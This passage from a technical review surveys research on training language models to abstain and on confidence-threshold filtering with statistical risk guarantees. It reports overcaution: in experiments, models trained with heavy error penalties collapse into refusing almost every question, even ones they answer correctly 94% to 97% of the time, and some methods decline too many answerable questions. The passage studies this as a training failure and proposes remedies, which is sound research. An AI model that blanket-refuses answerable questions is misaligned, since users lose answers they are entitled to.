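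Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. When Llama was given documents, it declined 15.4% of the CRAG questions after training with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with a reward of 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. The reward of 0 gave the best score, but that score was correct answers minus wrong ones, so abstaining counted as 0. If abstaining counts as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at 51.6 against 49.2 for the model trained with 0. Developers should therefore set the training reward according to how much abstaining is worth in actual use.

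In another variant, they rewarded abstention on the questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The average score fell from 25.6 with the ternary version to 23.2 with this one. They suggest that the fixed labels no longer matched what the model knew.

### How a model can drift into refusing everything

With a penalty of 1, a wrong answer loses as much as a correct answer gains. Many uses need a larger penalty, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with one can make a model stop answering altogether.

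Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones correctly, as in one of their simulations. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5, so the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages about 0.23 points per question, compared with −1.48 for answering everything and 0 for answering nothing.

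A model that starts out answering almost everything can therefore raise its reward a lot just by answering fewer questions. If it can't yet tell the two kinds of question apart, it answers fewer of both. The average reward rises towards 0, so the training curve seems to show improvement even though coverage is falling sharply.

One would expect the easy questions to pull the model back, helped by the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Che and colleagues show why neither does. Let a be the probability of answering and v the logit that determines it, with a = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)). If answering a question earns m points on average, training pushes v by

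a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the penalty. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets almost no evidence that answering would be rewarded, and the penalty's pull back towards its old behavior is scaled down by the same factor.

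The penalty for moving away from the original model is also too small to prevent total refusal. If the model originally answers 88% of the time, refusing everything incurs a penalty of only 2.12β, or 0.02 points if β is 0.01, while in the example it increases the reward by about 1.3 points.

The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every training question loses points on average. In the example, this is true with a penalty of 4.5 but not with a penalty of 1.
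- The questions share a confidence signal with a limited range, so that losses on hard questions also reduce answering on easy ones. If each question had its own independent v, the model would settle close to the correct decision on each.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

In the simulations, the model could in principle recover, but the time needed grows exponentially with how far its signal must move. With a penalty of 4.5 and a strong confidence signal, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions, while the trained model answered none.

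### Why the chosen penalty can turn into 1

GRPO adds a separate problem when answers become rare. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions, each with a reward of 0, and one answer. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the answer's reward, so a correct answer worth 1 point has an advantage of 2.65, and a wrong one has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point, 4.5 or 100. Groups that contain only abstentions have no effect on the reward part of training.

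The model therefore learns as if the penalty for every error were 1 point, which moves the threshold to 0.5. If the model would get a question right 70% of the time and the penalty is 4.5, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so it should abstain. But the average advantage of answering is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = 1.06, so training encourages it to answer. Once a typical group contains several answers, the chosen penalty takes effect again and training discourages answering. On questions between the two thresholds, the model ends up answering about once per group, so its abstention rate depends on the group size.

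Che and colleagues confirmed this by calculating every possible group outcome and training a small gate on top of a frozen language model. With rare answers, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones is a common way to speed up training, but it does not help here because it leaves the total push per sampled response unchanged.

### Collapse in real language models

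For the main experiments, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5 on a mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse". They used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the problem with GRPO can't explain the results.

On 500 new questions that the version with 1.5 billion parameters could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the reward's gradient was 0 and the pull towards the original model was almost 0.

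The seven-billion-parameter version was run once. It was more cautious to begin with, and when offered the choice of whether to answer, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It recovered only after the point at which a developer would ordinarily have stopped training, and by the end the median was back at 1.0 and the mean at 0.65.

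How often this happens in practice is uncertain. The experiments used one family of models, short questions, a forced choice at the first token and question mixes chosen to trigger the problem. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts how strongly training favors abstention based on each question's difficulty. Che and colleagues note that TIAR and TruthRL both used a penalty of 1, and suggest that answering may not have lost points on average in those studies.

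TruthRL's results only partly support this second explanation. Without documents, the original Qwen2.5 7B got 30.6% of the CRAG test questions right and 48.1% wrong, so answering probably lost points on average in training too. After training, it got 24.9% right and only 8.7% wrong, so it had become much more cautious without refusing every question. Models may be better at separating easy from hard questions when they can reason first and refuse in their own words than when they must decide with their first token.

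### Reporting confidence during training

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and a program applies the threshold only when the model is in use. The reward they tested is

reward = 2y + 1 − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the constant, this is RLCR's reward with twice the weight on correctness. RLCR's weight of 1 leaves one weak spot, where a model that is always wrong and always reports a confidence of 0 has no immediate incentive to improve. Any larger weight removes it. Since every response contains an answer, the model keeps receiving evidence about what it can do, and the push on c fades only as c approaches the true probability.

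With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same question mix, the share of easy questions whose confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. A small linear probe produced these confidences from the model's activations. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model writes out. Earlier experiments showed that written confidence at first often takes the same few high values.

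### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

Other researchers keep abstention in training and try to prevent collapse by changing its reward as training proceeds. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, first tested fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for abstaining, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with a reward of 0.5 or 0.8, its abstention rate rose to 100%. The model solved 19% of the test problems before training, so the average reward for answering was probably lower than the reward for abstaining, as Che and colleagues' first condition requires. The collapse is also evidence that the problem extends beyond a forced first token, because the model reasoned before it abstained.

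Qwen3-8B, which solved 75% of the same problems, almost never abstained with any of the fixed rewards. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a second failure, because abstention has a negative advantage when a group contains many correct answers. But their condition for this simplifies to saying that the share of correct attempts is greater than the reward for abstaining, and on such a question answering is the better choice.

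UCPO changes the calculation in two ways. It compares correct and wrong answers only with each other, and it sets the advantage of abstaining to a multiple g of a correct answer's advantage:

g = W / (U + W) · (1 − U) − R / (R + W) · U

R, W and U are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, g is 0.69, so training encourages abstention. With one right answer, one wrong one and six abstentions, g is −0.34, so training discourages it. Only groups with at least one right answer and at least one wrong answer count.

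This prevented total refusal. On mathematics, Llama declined 39% of the problems after UCPO, and 28.5% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 20.1% after ordinary GRPO. When Zeng and colleagues removed the adjustable multiple but kept the separate comparison, the model declined about 80% of the questions, both in mathematics and on multiple-choice tests, so the adjustment is what limits abstention.

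UCPO may have made models too cautious on multiple-choice tests, where Llama declined 47% of the questions. For both models, UCPO gave the highest accuracy on answered questions but the lowest F1 score, which also counts the correct answers lost. Zeng and colleagues argue that many of the lost answers were lucky guesses. When they checked, the GRPO version of Qwen3-8B correctly answered 46% of the questions that the UCPO version had declined, compared with 73% of all questions, so the declined questions were clearly harder. But on one of the two tests, the GRPO version got 55% of the declined questions right, which is enough to justify answering if the penalty for an error is 1 point.

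UCPO's formula leads to imprecise decisions. Training stops changing the abstention rate on a question when g reaches 0. If 90% of the attempts at a question are correct, this happens when the model abstains 22% of the time. If only 10% are correct, it happens at 72%, so the model still answers 28% of the time. A model that used a confidence threshold between 10% and 90% would always answer the first question and never the second. UCPO avoids collapse by aiming for a mixture of answers and abstentions, and its formula has no term for how harmful an error is.

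UCPO also helped with questions that have no proper answer. On five multiple-choice sets from *AbstentionBench*, it abstained on 61% of such questions, compared with 40% for a fixed reward of 0.5 and 0% for GRPO. About a third of its abstentions were on questions that did have an answer.

Two other methods set the reward separately for each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that use a search engine, first estimates the probability p that the model answers a question correctly. It then rewards abstaining with roughly 1 − p, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if p is below 0.5. It also corrects for too much or too little abstention in each batch of questions. The estimates come from an earlier version of the model, so they can go out of date, as supervised labels do.

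*REIN* (2026) avoids this by sampling from the current model. It counts a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one sampled answer is correct, and penalizes abstaining on it. Cheng and colleagues, at the opposite extreme, require ten correct answers out of ten. With eight samples, a question the model gets right only 10% of the time would pass *REIN*'s test 57% of the time, and training would then discourage the model from abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

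## Is it better to train abstention in or to filter answers afterwards?

A developer can train a model to abstain, or let it answer everything and have a separate program discard low-confidence answers. Researchers have largely developed the two approaches separately and score them differently, so published results rarely show which works better.

### Why the usual scores can't settle the question

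*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate, which here means wrong answers as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%). The second has the higher accuracy, with correct answers to 72% of all questions against 4.95%. Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold. If the second model answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, it might also get 99% of those right.

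Each of these scores implicitly assigns a value to abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error, while the hallucination rate counts it as a correct answer. TruthRL uses accuracy minus the hallucination rate, which values an abstention halfway between the two. Accuracy on only the answered questions ignores how many questions the model declined.

The two methods should be compared at equal coverage. A model trained to abstain has one coverage and one risk, but a filter's threshold can be adjusted to reach any coverage. If the trained model answers 73% of the questions, the filter should release the 73% of its answers with the highest confidence. The method with the lower risk is better at that coverage.

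### Better answers or better choices?

Zhang and colleagues compared filtering with TruthRL, a training method that rewards abstaining more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. They applied the filters to the same models before TruthRL training. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model Qwen3 8B, and they had to answer factual questions in TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions from memory.

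At a fixed coverage, a method can lower its risk only by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The researchers separate the two exactly:

r = r₀ / c − A − D · (1 − c) / c

Here r is the risk, c is the coverage and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. A filter doesn't change the answers, so its A is 0.

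The table applies this to Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages. The filter uses semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

| Per 100 TriviaQA questions | Semantic-entropy filter | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the starting model | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Errors corrected by training, net | 0 | 4.5 |
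| Wrong answers left | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Questions answered | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL had a clearly lower risk than the filter, but it withheld slightly fewer wrong answers. Results were similar for the other combinations of model and question set. On average, the starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and on 84.6% of those for which the filter withheld an answer. TruthRL's better answers lowered its risk in all nine combinations, by an average of 5.1 percentage points.

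The result depends on a good confidence signal. When P(True) was used to decide which answers to withhold, 74.8% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with only 59.5% when the probability of the answer's tokens was used. The paper's figures imply that about 55% would have been wrong if answers had been withheld at random, so answer probability was hardly better than chance. All the models reasoned before answering, and Althoubi also found that this makes answer probability less reliable.

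The formula slightly favors TruthRL because it scores declined questions using the starting model's answers. If the model learned an answer during training but still declines the question, the formula counts this as a good decision.

### Train for accuracy, then filter

If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, ordinary training for accuracy followed by a filter should work equally well. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS (train for accuracy, then post-hoc select). In the first stage, reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the prompt doesn't offer the option to abstain. This setup also avoids the collapse into total refusal that Che and colleagues described.

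In the second stage, the trained model answers every question, and a probe estimates whether each answer is correct. The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's activations at the end of the response. The researchers fitted it to graded answers from the trained model, then set its threshold to match the coverage of each rival method. The rivals were TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining; R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say when it is unsure; and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. All of them started from the same models and used the same training questions.

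| Rival method | Average coverage | Rival's risk | Probe filter, no accuracy training | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0.5 | 55% | 28.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns 0 | 56% | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining earns −0.5 | 55% | 27.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
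| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS with a probe had a mean risk 8.1 points below R-Tuning, 9.4 below UCPO and 1.5 below TruthRL. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than filtering the answers of a model with no extra training.

The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, including all nine with Qwen3 but only eight of the 18 with the other two models. Its risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3 and 0.30 points higher on the other models. The 27 comparisons are also far from independent, because the three versions of TruthRL had similar coverage and were compared with the same TAPS model each time. The experiment shows that TAPS can match TruthRL, but gives only weak evidence that it is generally better.

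Accuracy training accounts for much of TAPS's performance. It reduced the filter's risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average. It raised accuracy in every combination, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but sometimes damaged the confidence signals. For Llama, answer probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was less affected, probably because the researchers refitted it after training.

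TAPS's clearest advantage is that users can change its coverage at any time. Retraining TruthRL with a different reward barely changed its coverage. In eight of the nine combinations, the coverage of its three versions was within 5 points of one another. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 answered almost everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, and further increases had little consistent effect. The TruthRL paper had reported more control over coverage when Llama was given documents to read.

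A developer can also filter the answers of a model trained with TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3, using a probe as the filter. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination was sometimes better than TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS was better near TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA, the two were about equal. Such a filter can only remove answers, so it can't raise coverage when the trained model is too cautious.

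These results come from short factual questions and open models with at most eight billion parameters. Each model was tested on the kind of question it had trained on, which favors probes. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside users. Semantic entropy doesn't need this access, but it requires ten extra samples per question here, and TAPS with semantic entropy beat TruthRL by only 0.17 points on average. The comparison also excluded questions on which any method produced an unusable response, but a real system would have to handle such responses.

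### ASPIRE, an earlier design

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) had already separated the two stages in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using a method called ASPIRE. They kept the language model frozen and trained two soft prompts, which are strings of adjustable numbers that the model processes like words. The first improved the answers. They then generated ten answers to each training question, graded them, and trained the second to make the model label answers "correct" or "wrong". The first prompt stayed fixed during this stage, so learning to judge answers couldn't make them worse. The final confidence score combined this judgment with the probability of the answer.

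ASPIRE had an AUROC of 80.3% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, when tested with OPT, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 74.6% on the same answers. The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage rose from 91.2% to 92.6%.

Training the model to answer had a much larger effect on this area. With semantic entropy as the filter, the first soft prompt alone raised the area from 76.3% to 91.2% and accuracy from 61% to 80%. This fits the later finding that improving the answers can matter more than choosing better which ones to keep. However, the task was to find answers in a supplied passage, and a small model can get much better at that without learning more facts. On TriviaQA, where OPT had to answer from memory, the same step raised the area only from 40.7% to 53.6%.

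ASPIRE ties the filter to one kind of training and one confidence score, and the largest model Chen and colleagues trained was the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT. TAPS works with any method of training for accuracy and any confidence signal.

### How a threshold can carry a guarantee

A filter's threshold can also come with a statistical guarantee, like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv gave for image classifiers. A developer grades the model's answers to held-out questions, then calculates an upper confidence bound for each possible threshold, which is a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. The developer then picks the lowest threshold whose bound stays below the target error rate.

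Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use two such bounds. With k errors among n released answers and an allowed failure probability of δ, the Hoeffding bound is

k / n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers is exactly δ. It is usually tighter but has no equally simple formula.

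Suppose the target risk is 10%, the allowed failure probability is 5%, and a developer has graded 1,000 answers. The developer decides in advance to test three thresholds. Each test could by chance accept a threshold whose risk is above 10%, so each gets a third of the 5%.

| Lowest confidence released | Answers released | Wrong | Observed risk | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
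| 0.8 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 9.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 56 | 7.0% | 12.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 81 | 9.0% | 13.8% | 11.2% |

All three thresholds seem to meet the target based on observed risk alone. The Hoeffding bound supports only a threshold of 0.8, while the Clopper–Pearson bound also supports 0.7, which raises coverage from 60% to 80%. With either bound, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true risk is above 10%.

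If the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, the guarantee still holds but coverage is low. A developer can calculate the same bound for a model trained to abstain, but has no threshold to adjust if that model misses the target.

Strict error-rate targets require many graded answers. Even with no errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate, with a 5% failure probability, stays above 10% until 29 released answers have been graded. A target of 5% requires 59 graded answers, and a target of 1% requires 299.

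Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with semantic entropy, splitting each set of questions in half 100 times. With a 10% risk target and the Clopper–Pearson bound, the TriviaQA answers that passed the filter had an average risk of 8.6% to 9.2%. Coverage ranged from 52% for a small Qwen model to 99.9% for the largest model, which made few errors even without a filter. With a 5% target and the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no acceptable threshold in any of the 100 splits. The guarantee concerns how often the risk exceeds the target, so these averages don't fully test it.

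Conformal prediction methods are related, but some give a different guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, they may produce a set of options that contains the right one 90% of the time. A system that answers only when this set has a single option can still be wrong on more than 10% of the questions it answers. If 30 of 100 questions have single-option sets, and all ten sets that miss the right option are among them, a third of the answers are wrong.

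### Thresholds that pass by luck

The more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely a bad one is to pass. Dong and Shinnou account for this in their proof by dividing the failure probability among a fixed list of thresholds, as in the example. In their experiments, however, they tried every observed score as a threshold and used the full failure probability each time. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping when a threshold fails, and the algorithm they describe doesn't stop, so their guarantee doesn't cover the procedure they ran.

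*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the correct version. Candidate thresholds are chosen on one half of the graded data and tested on the other half, from strictest to most permissive. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full failure probability because a threshold is tested only if all the stricter ones have passed. But an unlucky failure at the start ends the procedure. This happened in one of the paper's six runs with a 5% target, although later thresholds would have passed. In four other runs, no threshold passed.

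Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, prove that a similar shortcut can fail in a method called LEC, which aims for a weaker guarantee about the risk averaged over possible sets of held-out questions. With a 10% target, LEC accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is at most a tenth of the number of released answers. Four errors in 40 answers fail this test, but five errors in 60 pass, so a looser threshold can pass after a stricter one has failed. LEC takes the loosest threshold that passes, which may have passed by luck. They constructed a case where this pushes the true risk above the target, even though all the questions come from the same source. To fix this, they first establish a safe threshold on separate data, then search only a limited distance beyond it.

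### Separate thresholds for groups of questions

A guarantee on the overall error rate can still allow too many errors on some kinds of question. If half of the released answers are to easy questions with a 4% error rate and half are to hard ones with a 14% error rate, the overall error rate is 9%. That meets a 10% target, even though the error rate on hard questions is above it.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a separate threshold for each group of questions. They divide the failure probability among the groups so that the guarantee covers all of them at once. If an answer doesn't pass its group's threshold, or the group has too few graded examples to set one, the system tries the threshold of a broader group. They set the broader threshold using only the questions that the narrower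 groups leave unanswered, since these tend to be harder.

The test used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, split into easy, medium and hard groups by the model's own confidence. With one threshold for all questions, Qwen3 4B exceeded the 10% risk target in 11% of 500 random splits, although the allowed failure probability was 5%. This may be partly because the procedure tried 100 thresholds without dividing the failure probability among them. The small test sets also make the measured risk vary by chance. With a separate threshold for each group, Qwen3 never exceeded the target, but its coverage fell from 85% to 48%. For Llama 3.1 8B, violations fell from 9% to zero and coverage from 70% to 48%.

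Salem and colleagues then repeated the comparison at equal coverage, and most of the advantage of group thresholds disappeared. When a single threshold released as many answers as the group thresholds did, the worst group exceeded the target in 1.0% of the splits for Qwen3 with either method. For Llama, it did so in 2.0% of the splits with the single threshold and 2.2% with group thresholds. Group thresholds had helped mainly by making the system answer less. They still reach a safe coverage automatically, whereas the single threshold had to copy its coverage from them.

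Group thresholds also can't help a model that makes too many errors. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen3 4B and Google's Gemma 3 4B were wrong more than 56% of the time. No useful threshold met the 10% target, so both models abstained on everything.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that the held-out questions and the future ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change any of the probabilities. We can then use the error rate on the held-out questions to estimate the rate on future ones. If the distribution of questions changes, the same threshold can have a different risk, and the bound no longer applies. In the example with easy and hard questions, the overall risk rises from 9% to 12% if 80% of the released answers are to hard questions.

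Salem and colleagues tested this by raising the share of hard questions from a third to a half. With a single threshold, risk then exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3 and 32% for Llama, while with separate thresholds it never did. Separate thresholds protect against this kind of change because if risk is below 10% in every group, it is also below 10% in any mixture of the groups. But they don't protect against a new kind of question or a change in how the model answers.

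Even changing the prompt can make an existing threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3 to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the model's risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold using graded answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67% to 36%.

Saeed and colleagues found the same problem with unfamiliar questions. They set thresholds for a 10% risk on tasks such as classifying news and answering science questions, then applied them to MMLU. The released answers were wrong 27.3% of the time for Qwen3 0.6B and 16.0% for Qwen3 4B. They also tried a monitor that switches to a stricter threshold when it detects that the questions have changed. This lowered the risk to 9.9% for the 0.6B model and 12.5% for the 4B model, but 44% and 84% of their respective simulated question streams still exceeded the target. They state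 that no guarantee is possible for changes that the graded data don't cover.

The dependable remedy is to grade the model's answers to some of the new questions and reset the threshold. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, 25 graded questions were too few to support any threshold. With 100, Llama could answer 56% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%, about as many as with the full set.
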